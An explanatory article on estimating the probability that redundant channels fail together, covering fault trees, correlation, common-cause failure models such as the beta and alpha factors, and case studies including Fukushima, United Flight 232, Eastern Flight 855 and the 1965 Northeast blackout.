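# Risk models for systems with backups, and what happens when the backups fail together

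## How backups are turned into a probability

Redundancy means giving a system more ways of doing a critical job than the job needs, so that some can fail without harm. Airliners have more than one engine, and hospitals keep diesel generators in case the mains supply fails. Each way of doing the job, main or backup, is called a channel. Risk models estimate the joint failure probability, the chance that all the channels the job depends on fail on the same occasion. Designers use this estimate to decide how many channels to install, and regulators use it to judge whether the system is safe enough.

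Multiplying the channels' separate failure probabilities gives a very small estimate of the probability that all of them fail. This is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one channel doesn't change the failure probability of the others. Most of the difficulty in the subject comes from this condition.

### Arrangements of channels

Channels in parallel all run at once, and any one of them can do the job alone. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual for NASA, gives the example of an electrical line supplied by two fuel cells and a battery. The line loses power only if all three fail. A standby backup sits idle until it is needed, like a battery that takes over when the normal supply fails. Other systems need several working channels at once. A cooling system might need two of its three pumps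 to start and run for 12 hours, so it can lose one pump but not two. Engineers call this a k-of-n system, where n is the number of channels installed and k is the number needed. A parallel system is a k-of-n system where k is 1.

Redundancy always relates to a particular function, and extra hardware can help with one function while harming another. The NASA manual gives the example of two valves side by side on a mission with two phases. In each phase, at least one valve must open, and both must be closed at the end of the phase. Each valve has a 1-in-10,000 chance of not opening and a 2-in-10,000 chance of not closing in each phase. The second valve provides a backup for opening but makes a failure to close more likely, because either valve sticking open spoils the shut-off. The pair fails on about 8 missions in 10,000, compared with about 6 for a single valve with the same figures.

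Analysts usually give each channel a failure probability per demand, which is the chance that it does not work when the system needs it. A relief valve that stays shut after the pressure has passed its limit has failed on demand. For standby channels, the probability depends heavily on testing, since a channel can break while idle and nobody will notice until the next test or emergency. If a channel breaks at a constant rate of λ per hour and a crew tests it every T hours, a breakdown goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. The chance that the channel is broken at a random moment is therefore roughly ½λT. A standby pump that breaks once in 100,000 hours of waiting, with a test every 1,000 hours, has a failure probability of about 0.005 from this source. Testing twice as often would halve it. The analyst then adds the chance that the pump starts but stops before the job is over.

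### Fault trees and cut sets

A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that produce a system failure. H. A. Watson devised the method at Bell Laboratories in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, and the aircraft and nuclear industries later adopted it. The analyst writes the system failure at the top, lists its immediate causes below it, then the causes of those, and stops at basic failures for which data exist. Gates connect the levels. An AND gate means the upper event happens only if all the events below it happen, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

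Take two pumps, either of which can do the cooling alone, and let both draw electricity from one supply. Pump 1 fails if its machinery breaks (M1) or if the supply fails (E). Pump 2 fails if its own machinery breaks (M2) or, again, if the supply fails. So:

cooling fails = (M1 or E) and (M2 or E)

Multiplying this out gives four combinations: M1 with M2, M1 with E, E with M2, and E with itself. The second and third add nothing, because E brings the cooling down without any help. What remains is:

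cooling fails = E, or (M1 and M2)

These are the tree's two minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a group of basic failures that together cause the system to fail, but would not if any one of them were removed. To get the probability of system failure, the analyst multiplies the probabilities within each cut set and adds the results. If each pump's machinery fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the supply on 1 in 10,000, the result is 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.001, or about 1 in 10,000. Squaring each pump's total failure probability (0.0011) would instead give about 1.2 in a million, which is too low by a factor of more than 80. This mistake is easy to make in a large tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that if one basic failure appears under two names, the calculation will treat a single failure as two separate ones.

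Adding the probabilities of the cut sets slightly overstates the total, because it double-counts occasions when two cut sets occur together. With basic probabilities below 0.1, the error is generally within 10 per cent, which is small compared with the uncertainty in most failure data. The number of cut sets is a bigger problem. Some trees have over a million minimal cut sets, and programs leave out those whose product of probabilities falls below a cutoff such as 10⁻¹². This is reasonable if the products are right, but a cut set of five channels at 0.001 each has a product of 10⁻¹⁵ and is left out, even though its true probability could be far higher if the five share a weakness.

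### The product rule and what it promises

For any two failures A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

This holds always. The chance of both is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second on those occasions when the first has happened. If A's failure makes no difference to B, then P(B given A) is simply P(B), and

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

which is the formal statement of independence. At the other extreme B fails whenever A does. Then P(B given A) is 1, the joint failure probability is P(A), and the backup is worth nothing.

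With a third channel, the general formula becomes P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). Replacing it with P(A) × P(B) × P(C) assumes that each conditional probability equals the unconditional one. This is a strong assumption for the third channel, which must be as reliable on the rare occasions when the other two have just failed as it is on an ordinary day. If every channel's failure probability is unaffected by the failure of the others, n channels that each fail with probability p all fail together with probability pⁿ.

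Systems that need k of n channels require some counting as well. Such a system fails once n − k + 1 channels have failed. The probability that one particular group of j channels fails while the rest work is pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, and there are C(n, j) groups of that size, so

P(system fails) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from n − k + 1 to n

The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, uses a system of three components that fails if any two of them fail. Three components, each working or broken, make eight combinations. The system fails in four of them: three with exactly two components broken, and one with all three broken. The formula gives a failure probability of 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which simplifies to 3p² − 2p³. The table compares this arrangement with others for channels that fail on 1 demand in 1,000.

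| Arrangement | Failures that bring it down | Formula | Result at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three channels, all needed | any 1 | 1 − (1 − p)³ | 3 in 1,000 |
| One channel | 1 | p | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three channels, two needed | any 2 | 3p² − 2p³ | 3 in 1 million |
| Two channels, one needed | both | p² | 1 in 1 million |
| Three channels, one needed | all 3 | p³ | 1 in 1 billion |

The bottom row shows why the rule is appealing. With three channels of ordinary quality, a system that faced one demand every hour would go about 114,000 years between failures on average. A fourth channel would reduce the probability of failure per demand to 1 in a trillion.

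Stamatelatos and colleagues do the same three-channel calculation in their manual, but they call system failure probabilities of 10⁻⁹ or lower "fictitious". They take such values as a sign that the analyst has missed the more likely ways for the system to fail.

Zio's lecture slides on reliability, *Dependent Failures*, give an example with components that each fail with probability 0.2. To bring the system's failure probability down to about 10⁻¹⁰, the product rule gives 14 or 15 components in parallel, since 0.2¹⁴ is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.2¹⁵ is 0.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. But if they all share one power supply that fails with probability 10⁻⁵, the supply is a cut set with a single member. The system then fails with a probability of at least 10⁻⁵, some 60,000 times the figure for 14 components. This is a simple common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables several components.

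Most of the components in that design are wasted. Seven of them have a joint failure probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is close to that of the supply. The whole system, including the supply, fails with a probability of about 1.26 × 10⁻⁵ with eight components and 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ with fourteen. The last six components therefore reduce the probability of system failure by a fifth, whereas the product rule alone would give a reduction by a factor of more than 15,000.

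Dependence between failures can make a system more reliable. If a system needs every one of its components, failures that tend to coincide stop it on fewer separate occasions. In the formula P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), a larger overlap means a smaller total. Zio notes that assuming independence gives predictions that are too optimistic for components in parallel, such as backups, and too cautious for components in series.

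### Limits that hold without independence

An analyst who knows two failure probabilities, p₁ and p₂, and nothing at all about how the failures relate can still say something:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ the smaller of p₁ and p₂

The upper limit holds because every joint failure is also a failure of the better channel, so joint failure cannot be more probable than failure of that channel. The lower limit follows from the addition formula above. P(A or B) cannot exceed 1, so P(A and B) must be at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. For example, two bad channels that fail with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6 must fail together at least 30 per cent of the time. For good channels, p₁ + p₂ is less than 1, so the lower limit is zero.

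If two channels each fail with probability 0.001, the probability that both fail is between 0 and 0.001. Multiplying the two probabilities, which assumes independence, gives one in a million, close to the bottom of that range. Dependence can make the true figure up to a thousand times larger. If one channel tends to work when the other fails, dependence lowers the figure, but by one in a million at most. Adding a third or a tenth channel at 0.001 doesn't reduce the upper limit, so an analyst can justify the extra channels only by what they can show about dependence.

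If the analyst assumes that one failure never makes another less likely, the range narrows because its lower limit becomes the product of the separate failure probabilities. Zio describes how the Reactor Safety Study, a 1970s American assessment of nuclear power plants, used the geometric average of the two limits, which is the square root of the lower limit times the upper one. For three channels that each have a failure probability of 0.001, that gives the square root of 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³, which is one in a million instead of one in a billion. Zio adds that the method has no proven theoretical foundation. It uses no information about the channels except their separate failure probabilities.

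A better estimate needs a measure of the dependence itself, and the simplest is the correlation, ρ. Let X be 1 if the first channel fails on a given demand and 0 if it works, and let Y be the same for the second. If both channels have failure probability p, the average of X is p. Its variance is the average of X² minus the square of the average, and since X² equals X when X is only ever 0 or 1, that comes to p − p², or p(1 − p). The covariance of X and Y is the average of XY minus p², and XY is 1 only when both channels fail, so the covariance is P(both fail) − p². The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives

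P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the product rule and the second is the correction. If p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, the first term is 0.000001 and the second is 0.00000999, so joint failure is about 11 times as likely as the product rule predicts. In most statistical work, a researcher would report a correlation of 0.01 as no relationship.

In a million demands, each channel fails about 1,000 times. If the channels failed independently, about 1 of the first channel's 1,000 failures would coincide with a failure of the second. With ρ = 0.01, about 11 do. The other 989 failures of each channel happen alone, so an engineer reading the maintenance records would see two channels that almost always fail separately.

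The error from assuming that channels fail independently depends on how the correlation between their failures, ρ, compares with the probability that a single channel fails, p. Once ρ exceeds p, the correction for correlation is larger than the independent term. Better channels have a smaller p, so a smaller correlation is enough to reach this point.

| Failure probability of each channel | Product rule | With ρ = 0.01 | Ratio |
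|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0109 | 1.09 |
| 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 |
| 0.0001 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 101 |

At this correlation, cutting each channel's failure probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 makes joint failure about eleven times rarer. If the channels failed independently, it would make joint failure a hundred times rarer. In the lower rows, P(both fail) is close to ρp, so ρ is roughly the fraction of one channel's failures in which the other also fails. This is close to what reliability engineers call the beta factor.

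For three channels, even the correlations between every pair do not determine the probability that all three fail together. If each channel has p = 0.001 and each pair has ρ = 0.01, that probability can be anywhere from zero, if no more than two channels ever fail together, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, if the third channel fails whenever any two do. The upper limit is about 11,000 times the one in a billion that the product rule gives.

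## How one cause defeats several backups

To reduce the correlation between channels' failures, an engineer has to know what causes it. The usual classification comes from a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Guidelines on Modeling Common-Cause Failures in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Mosleh, Rasmuson and Marshall, 1998), which engineers usually call NUREG/CR-5485. Mosleh and colleagues distinguish intrinsic dependence, which follows from how the system is designed to work, from extrinsic dependence, which comes from the surroundings or from people. The first four rows of the table are intrinsic and the last two are extrinsic.

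| Kind of dependence | How one failure or cause reaches other components | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional requirement | The state of A decides whether B has to work, or how hard | One pump stops and the other must carry the whole flow |
| Functional input | B needs something that A supplies | A pump has no electricity |
| Shared equipment | B and C both need A | Two pumps run on one supply |
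| Cascade | A's failure breaks B | A surge from a faulty supply burns out a motor |
| Physical environment | Heat, water, vibration or debris reaches several components | A burst pipe floods a pump room |
| Human action | One person or instruction introduces the same error several times | A crew leaves two valves shut after a test |

Functional input and cascade are easy to confuse, but the difference matters for repair. A pump that has lost its electricity works again when the supply returns, but a pump with a burnt-out motor doesn't.

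Analysts put intrinsic causes directly into the fault tree, as with the electricity supply that appeared under both pumps in the earlier example. They also model some extrinsic causes explicitly. They usually study fires, floods and earthquakes separately to work out what equipment each would affect, and they can add a specific human error to the tree as a basic failure. Many other causes, such as a contaminated batch of lubricant or an ambiguous line in a manual, are too obscure or too rare to have their own branch. Analysts cover these with a residual common-cause term for each group of similar components, which they estimate from records of past failures. They have to remove any event the tree already models from those records, or they will count it twice.

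The result depends on how the analyst groups components. Staff at the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory still use the definition in NUREG/CR-5485, which usually groups components with a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. They want revised guidance on forming these groups and on failures that cross from one reactor unit to another, and they warn that the uncertainties can sometimes lead analysts to overestimate shared failures. Analysts can also underestimate shared failures, because the model has no residual term for components outside any group and so treats any remaining dependence between them as zero.

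### Root cause and coupling factor

A common-cause failure needs a root cause, which is the basic reason a component fails, and a coupling factor, which is whatever the components share that lets the cause reach them all. In an example from Mosleh and colleagues, two relief valves fail because technicians set both with the same faulty calibration procedure. The error in the procedure is the root cause, and the use of one procedure for both valves is the coupling factor. If each valve had its own procedure, the error would have disabled only one of them. Sharing a procedure does no harm as long as the procedure is correct, so a system can run for years with a strong coupling factor that nobody notices.

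Better components reduce root causes, but they don't necessarily reduce the fraction of failures that are shared. Suppose a channel fails 100 times over a long period, 95 times alone and 5 times from a cause that also disables its backup. Halving the failures from every cause leaves 47.5 separate failures and 2.5 shared ones, so the shared fraction is still 5 per cent. If better bearings instead remove nine-tenths of the separate failures and none of the shared ones, the channel fails 14.5 times, about a seventh as often as before, and 34 per cent of those failures are shared. An analyst who applied the old 5 per cent to the improved channel would predict 0.7 shared failures instead of 5.

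### Flooded generators at Fukushima Daiichi

The six-reactor Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan could draw electricity from the grid, from 13 diesel generators and, for essential instruments and controls, from batteries. When the earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut every grid connection, 12 generators started as intended, while the other was out of service for maintenance. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 to 15 metres high reached the site, where the ground at Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had most recently estimated that a tsunami there would reach at most 6.1 metres.

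The International Atomic Energy Agency describes in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) how the water disabled the generators. It flooded generators in basements, the shoreline pumps that brought seawater to cool them, and the switchgear that distributed their output. Two air-cooled generators serving Units 2 and 4 stayed dry in a separate building, but the plant lost them too because their switchgear was under water. One air-cooled generator on higher ground at Unit 6 kept working and supplied Units 5 and 6. The flood also disabled the batteries at Units 1 and 2. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted over the following days.

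If each generator had a failure probability of 0.02 per demand, the formula for k-of-n systems would give a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ for losing at least 11 of 12. That calculation leaves out floods. In a fault tree that included them, a flood high enough to reach the electrical rooms would be a single-member cut set for each reactor it blacked out. Multiplying the probabilities of losing the grid and losing the generators would add another error, because the earthquake that cut the grid also caused the tsunami. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which Japan's parliament set up, found in its 2012 report that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power.

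### Three hydraulic systems in one tail

The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, and the pilots needed only one of them to fly and land. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) on United Airlines Flight 232 describes how the manufacturer kept the systems apart. A different engine drove each system through two pumps, either of which could supply full power. If an engine stopped, motor pumps could transfer power from another system without mixing the fluids, and a generator driven by the airstream could run an electric pump. The lines of system 1 ran along the left side of the fuselage and those of system 3 along the right. The designers ended system 3's lines short of the rearmost part of the tail to limit their exposure to fragments from the tail engine.

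All three of the DC-10's hydraulic systems had to reach the tail, because the elevators and rudder are there. On 19 July 1989, 67 minutes after take-off from Denver, the tail engine's front fan disk broke apart. A crack had grown from a defect in the metal, and the disk had passed six inspections in 17 years, the last of them 760 flights earlier. Fragments cut the lines of systems 1 and 3, and the force of the break-up fractured those of system 2. The flight engineer was working through the engine shutdown checklist when he saw that the hydraulic gauges read zero for pressure and fluid. The crew deployed the air-driven generator, but the pump it powered had no fluid to move. Most of the plane's backups protected against a loss of power to the pumps, so they could not help once the fluid was gone.

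The DC-10 had no manual controls to fall back on. The crew steered with the thrust of the two wing engines for 44 minutes and crashed while trying to land at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died in the accident and another died a month later.

Suppose each of the three hydraulic systems fails independently on 1 flight in 10,000. The product rule then gives a probability of 10⁻¹² that all three fail on the same flight. If the tail engine bursts on 1 flight in 10 million, and 1 burst in 20 disables all three systems, the probability of losing them this way is 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 5,000 times higher. These figures are illustrative, but any estimate of the second probability depends on how far and how hard the debris flies, not on how reliable the pumps are. The manufacturer had shown regulators that the design met a rule against any single engine failure endangering the aircraft.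 The NTSB concluded that the spread and energy of the debris exceeded the protection the design provided.

A fourth hydraulic system would not necessarily have helped. In 1985 a Japan Air Lines Boeing 747 lost all four hydraulic systems after a pressure bulkhead near the tail burst, and 520 of the 524 people on board died.

### One maintenance job on three engines

On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, a three-engine Lockheed L-1011, left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. Each engine had a chip detector, a magnetic plug in the oil line that collects metal particles as a warning of wear. Two rubber rings seal each plug, and either is enough to keep the oil in. According to the NTSB's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984), all six rings were missing.

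Two mechanics had replaced the detectors during the night. They normally collected them from the foreman's office with the rings already on. This time the cabinet was empty, so one of them took three detectors from the stockroom, in sealed bags tagged as ready for use. He fitted two by feel and his colleague fitted the third. Neither checked for rings. The work card required them to fit new ones, but they believed other staff did this, and signing for the step had become routine. They then turned each engine over for about 10 seconds and saw no leak, but Eastern's later tests showed that a leak took about 20 seconds to become noticeable.

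The oil pressure warning for engine 2 came on at 09:15, and the captain shut the engine down and turned back to Miami. About eight minutes later, the gauges showed no oil in any engine. The crew told controllers they believed the readings were faulty, and the captain later put the likelihood of all three engines running out of oil together at "one in millions". The crew looked for an electrical fault that could affect all the gauges, and learned that the oil quantity gauges shared a power source. They were treating the engines as independent and looking for a common cause only in the instruments, which the NTSB considered logical given what the crew knew. Engine 3 stopped at 09:28 and engine 1 five minutes later. The aircraft descended without power to about 4,000 feet before the crew restarted engine 2, which had less oil left than the two engines that had failed. The aircraft landed with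 nobody hurt.

The airline's records allow a rough test of the product rule. Eastern's engineers estimated that mechanics had changed more than 100,000 detectors since October 1981. Detector or seal problems had caused 12 earlier incidents, none of which stopped more than one engine. That is about 1.2 incidents per 10,000 changes. Under the product rule, the chance of all three engines failing is the cube of that rate, 1.7 × 10⁻¹², or one triple failure in nearly 600 billion maintenance visits. If mechanics changed all three detectors at each visit, Eastern had made about 33,000 visits when the triple failure happened. One event can't establish a rate, but even if the true rate was 1,000 times lower than one in 33,000, the product rule underestimated it by a factor of more than 10,000.

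The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984) criticises how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handled the 12 incidents. The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for Eastern knew about all of them. After the first four, the FAA made the airline revise the work card. It treated the later ones as isolated mistakes by individual mechanics, whom the airline disciplined or retrained. This approach dealt with one root cause at a time but left the coupling factors in place, because the same crew could still service every engine in one night from the same stock of parts. By contrast, when a lapse could have affected every redundant component in a system, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raise the common-cause probability for the whole group. In their experience, this often adds substantially to the assessed risk.

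### Five power lines sharing one load

In the blackout of 9 November 1965, the disconnection of one power line led to the disconnection of the four lines that ran parallel to it. The five lines carried power north from the Sir Adam Beck hydroelectric plant at Niagara towards Toronto. *Northeast Power Failure* (1965), a report by the Federal Power Commission, then the US regulator, describes the sequence. A protective relay, which disconnects a line when the load passes a set limit, disconnected the first line. Engineers had chosen the limit two years earlier, and by 1965 ordinary flows had grown close to it. The power shifted to the other four lines, and their relays disconnected them one after another, all within about 2.5 seconds. The plant's output then surged into New York State, and the disturbance left some 30 million people without electricity, in places for up to 13 hours.

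In NUREG/CR-5485's terms, this is a functional requirement dependence, because the failure of one line increased the load the others had to carry. If five lines share a load equally, losing one raises the load on each of the rest by a quarter. Losing a second raises it to 1.67 times the original, and losing a third to 2.5 times. The lines can therefore absorb the loss of one if they are running below 80 per cent of their limits, but above that, any single loss overloads the other four and all five fail.

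Five power lines that share a load can manage with four in the morning but need all five at the evening peak, when losing one overloads the rest. If each line has a 1-in-1,000 chance of disconnecting by itself during the peak, the chance of losing them all is about 5 in 1,000. Multiplying the five probabilities, as the product rule does, gives 10⁻¹⁵. That calculation would use failure records from lines under ordinary loads, which don't show how a line behaves once it has taken over its neighbours' share.

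### Defences and their gaps

Physical separation reduces coupling through location. It protects against a fire or a burst pipe if the hazard is smaller than the distance between the channels. The direction of separation also matters: the generators at Fukushima were in several buildings, but protection against a flood depended on separating them by height. Some channels have to converge because they do the same job in the same place, like the hydraulic lines in the DC-10's tail. Distance doesn't protect against a design fault or maintenance error that the channels share.

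Staggering maintenance keeps a crew from making the same error on every channel at once. If Eastern's mechanics had serviced one engine per night, the first flight would probably have exposed the missing rings before anyone touched the second engine, since most of the oil leaked out in little more than half an hour. Staggering tests also helps standby channels whose breakdowns are independent. For two of the standby pumps described earlier, with λT (breakdown rate times test interval) equal to 0.01, the product rule gives a joint failure probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. If a crew tests both on the same day, the average joint failure probability over the interval is higher, (λT)²/3 or 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, because both pumps are most likely to be broken just before the next test. Testing them half an interval apart lowers it to 5(λT)²/24, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. Staggering doesn't help with a fault that tests can't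 reveal, or one that stays hidden until crews have worked on every channel.

Using different staff prevents one person's mistake from reaching every channel. This protection can be limited, as on Flight 855, where two mechanics worked on the engines and both left out the seals. They had the same work card, the same parts and the same habit of relying on someone else to fit the seals. US rules for twin-engined airliners on routes far from an airport now restrict identical work on both engines during one visit. An airline that can't avoid it must use different technicians or have a second qualified person supervise, and in either case must test the result. The test matters most when the staff share an assumption, because it checks the engine directly, although Eastern's own test was too short to reveal the missing seals.

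Diversity means building the channels differently, so that a defect or condition that disables one is less likely to disable the others. An air-cooled generator doesn't need the seawater pumps that the flood destroyed. But the plant lost two of its three air-cooled generators because their switchgear failed, so everything a channel relies on has to be different too. Diverse equipment also needs more kinds of spare parts and more procedures, which can increase the number of separate failures. Designers who work from the same mistaken requirement can build the same weakness into different hardware, and separately written programs can contain the same faults.

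None of these four measures would reliably stop a cascade like the one in 1965. That takes spare capacity on each line, or controls that cut off some customers quickly enough to protect the rest.

A measure against one kind of failure can make another more likely. After failures in flight, the manufacturer of the L-1011's engines recommended in September 1981 checking chip detectors every 25 flight-hours instead of every 250. Eastern, which had been checking them about every 90 hours, began checking them about every 22. Mechanics could catch a worn bearing sooner, but they also opened the oil systems of all three engines about four times as often.

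## Formulas that add a common-cause term

Analysts must still estimate the probability of failure from shared causes that have no branch of their own in a fault tree. They have several formulas for this, most of them from the nuclear industry of the 1970s and 1980s. Some assume that a shared cause always disables every channel. Others allow it to disable only some channels, which is more realistic but requires more data.

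### A value between two limits

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear power, began the Reactor Safety Study in 1972. In *WASH-1400*, a history named after the study's report number, Bartel (2016) calls the study the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the probabilities of accidents with their consequences. General Electric had tried to calculate accident probabilities for the Hanford reactors in 1953 but failed, partly because its staff couldn't imagine every path to failure.

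An appendix to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) covers bounding techniques for shared failures. The team arrived at the geometric mean of the two limits, described earlier, by assuming a lognormal distribution between them, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and taking its median. For two channels that each fail with probability p, the estimate is

√(p² × p) = p^1.5

*Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) illustrates the method with an operator who may leave two valves shut after maintenance. If the probability of each error is 0.01, the probability of making both lies between 0.0001 and 0.01, and the method estimates it as 0.001. The study covers several errors of this kind, including one in which a crew that tested two containment spray pumps one right after the other every month could leave a valve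 in the wrong position on both.

A committee led by H. W. Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC and reported in 1978. Samanta and Mitra cite its report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues), for the objections that the geometric mean is an arbitrary choice and that the lower limit is often absurdly low. They add that the low limit lowers the estimate, and that the underestimate gets worse as the components become more reliable.

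Dividing p^1.5 by p gives √p, which is the fraction of one channel's failures that the other shares. Under the rule, this fraction therefore falls from 10 per cent for components with a failure probability of 0.01 to 1 per cent for components with a failure probability of 0.0001, and nothing in the method supports that drop.

The power industry's research institute, EPRI, compared the committee's report with its own reviews from 1975 and concluded that Lewis had found little new, which disputes the originality of the criticism but not its substance. Samanta and Mitra quote Lewis and colleagues as saying that most models will not give wildly different answers, and that using one is justified if the analyst estimates and states the uncertainty that comes from choosing it.

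### The beta factor and its floor

K. N. Fleming developed the beta-factor model at Gulf General Atomics for a risk assessment of gas-cooled reactors. The model divides a channel's failures into those that happen separately and those whose cause disables every channel. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of failures in the second group. If a channel has a total failure probability of Q per demand, the probability of a common-cause failure is βQ and that of a separate failure is (1 − β)Q.

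A system that needs only one of its n channels fails in two ways. Either all n channels fail separately, which has probability ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ, or the shared cause occurs, which has probability βQ. Adding these, and ignoring the tiny chance that both happen on the same demand, gives

Q_system = ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ + βQ

With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the formula gives the probability that both channels fail as 0.00095² + 0.00005, or about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. The first term, for independent failures, contributes less than 2 per cent of this. The table compares the result with those from the product rule and the geometric mean.

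| Channels, one needed | Product rule | Geometric mean | Beta factor, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 10⁻³⁰ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

For two channels, the geometric mean and the beta factor differ by a factor of less than 2, which fits what Lewis and colleagues said about the choice of model. For three channels they differ by a factor of 50, and for four by about 1,600.

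The last column stops falling because βQ doesn't depend on n. By definition, a shared cause disables every channel, including any that the designer adds later. In this model, only a smaller β or Q lowers the floor. Halving one while the other stays the same halves the floor, and halving Q also halves the number of repairs.

The floor is an assumption, and records from pairs of pumps can't show whether a shared cause would also disable a tenth pump. The assumption is most believable for identical channels in one room under one maintenance crew. If the tenth channel uses different equipment in a different building, the analyst has good reason to leave it out of the group, but must then justify how much dependence remains.

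Fleming and Raabe estimated β for six types of component and found values clustered between 0.1 and 0.2. They suggested that β might be a more fundamental measure than the rate of shared failures. Samanta and Mitra report that Apostolakis rejected this inference. Edwards and Watson objected to the ratio itself, because nobody had shown that shared and separate failures were similar in nature. The earlier example of better bearings supports their objection, since β rose from 5 to 34 per cent although the shared failures hadn't changed.

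The model also makes it easy to miscalculate the effect of an improvement. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* points out that lowering β while keeping Q fixed raises the separate part, (1 − β)Q. Suppose Q is 0.001 and β is 0.1, so the separate part is 0.0009 and the shared part is 0.0001. A new barrier between the channels then prevents half the shared failures. The separate part should stay at 0.0009 and Q should fall to 0.00095, but changing only β, to 0.05, raises the separate part to 0.00095. The C-factor model avoids this by defining the shared part as a fraction of the separate part, so removing shared failures lowers the total. The difference hardly affects the joint failure probability here, but it affects the number of breakdowns a plant should expect.

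### Failures of part of a group

In the beta-factor model, every failure involves either one channel or all of them, as Rausand explains. Those are the only possibilities in a system with two channels, but the model omits a third possibility in a system with three, where a cause can disable two channels and leave the other working.

Suppose a plant has tried to start all three pumps in a group 100,000 times. One pump failed alone on 288 occasions, two failed together on 9, and all three failed on 3. That makes 288 + 18 + 9 = 315 failures in 300,000 individual attempts, so Q, the probability that a given pump fails to start, is 0.00105. If the pumps failed independently at that rate, there would be about 0.3 double failures on average, compared with the 9 observed.

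An analyst estimating a beta factor must decide whether to count the double failures as shared. Counting them gives β = 27/315, or 0.086, and the model then predicts 9 triple failures in 100,000 demands, when there were 3. Counting only the triple failures gives β = 9/315, or 0.029, which predicts the 3 triple failures correctly but none of the shared double failures. Shared causes would have brought down a system that needs two of its three pumps 12 times, but the two beta factors predict 9 and 3, so no single value of β fits both this system and one that needs only one pump.

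The basic parameter model gives each size of failure its own probability. Q₁ is the probability that a particular channel fails alone, Q₂ that a particular pair fails together, and Q₃ that all three do. Three channels contain three possible pairs, so the records give

Q₁ = 288/300,000 = 9.6 × 10⁻⁴

Q₂ = 9/300,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁵

Q₃ = 3/100,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁵

A given pump can fail alone, with either of its two neighbours, or with both, so Q = Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃, which again comes to 0.00105. Rausand credits the general form of these estimates to *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1988). For a group of m channels, the analyst divides the number of failures of size k by C(m, k) times the number of demands.

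The difficulty is that maintenance records often don't include the number of demands. Two other models describe the same failures using fractions, and Q comes from the best source for the type of component.

The multiple Greek letter model extends the beta factor. Here β is the fraction of a channel's failures that at least one other channel shares, and γ is the fraction of those shared failures that involve at least two others. A group of four needs a third letter, δ, and so on. For a group of three,

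Q₁ = (1 − β)Q

Q₂ = ½β(1 − γ)Q

Q₃ = βγQ

The formula includes ½ because a channel's double failures divide equally between the other two channels. With β = 27/315 and γ = 9/27 from the pump records, the formulas reproduce the three probabilities above. Setting γ to 1 removes double failures and reduces the model to the beta-factor model.

The alpha-factor model counts failure events instead of failed channels. Of the 300 pump events, 288 were single failures, 9 were double and 3 were triple, so α₁ is 0.96, α₂ is 0.03 and α₃ is 0.01. The triple failures account for 9 of the 315 pump failures but only 3 of the 300 events. Counting events is better for judging uncertainty because a triple failure is one observation of a shared cause. An analyst who enters it as three separate observations will be too confident in the result.

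### Alpha factors and the timing of tests

To turn alpha factors into probabilities, an analyst must know how the crew tests the channels. In staggered testing, the crew tests one channel at a time at evenly spaced intervals. The usual formula also assumes that a crew that finds one channel broken checks the others at once. For a group of m channels, it is

Qₖ = αₖQ / C(m − 1, k − 1)

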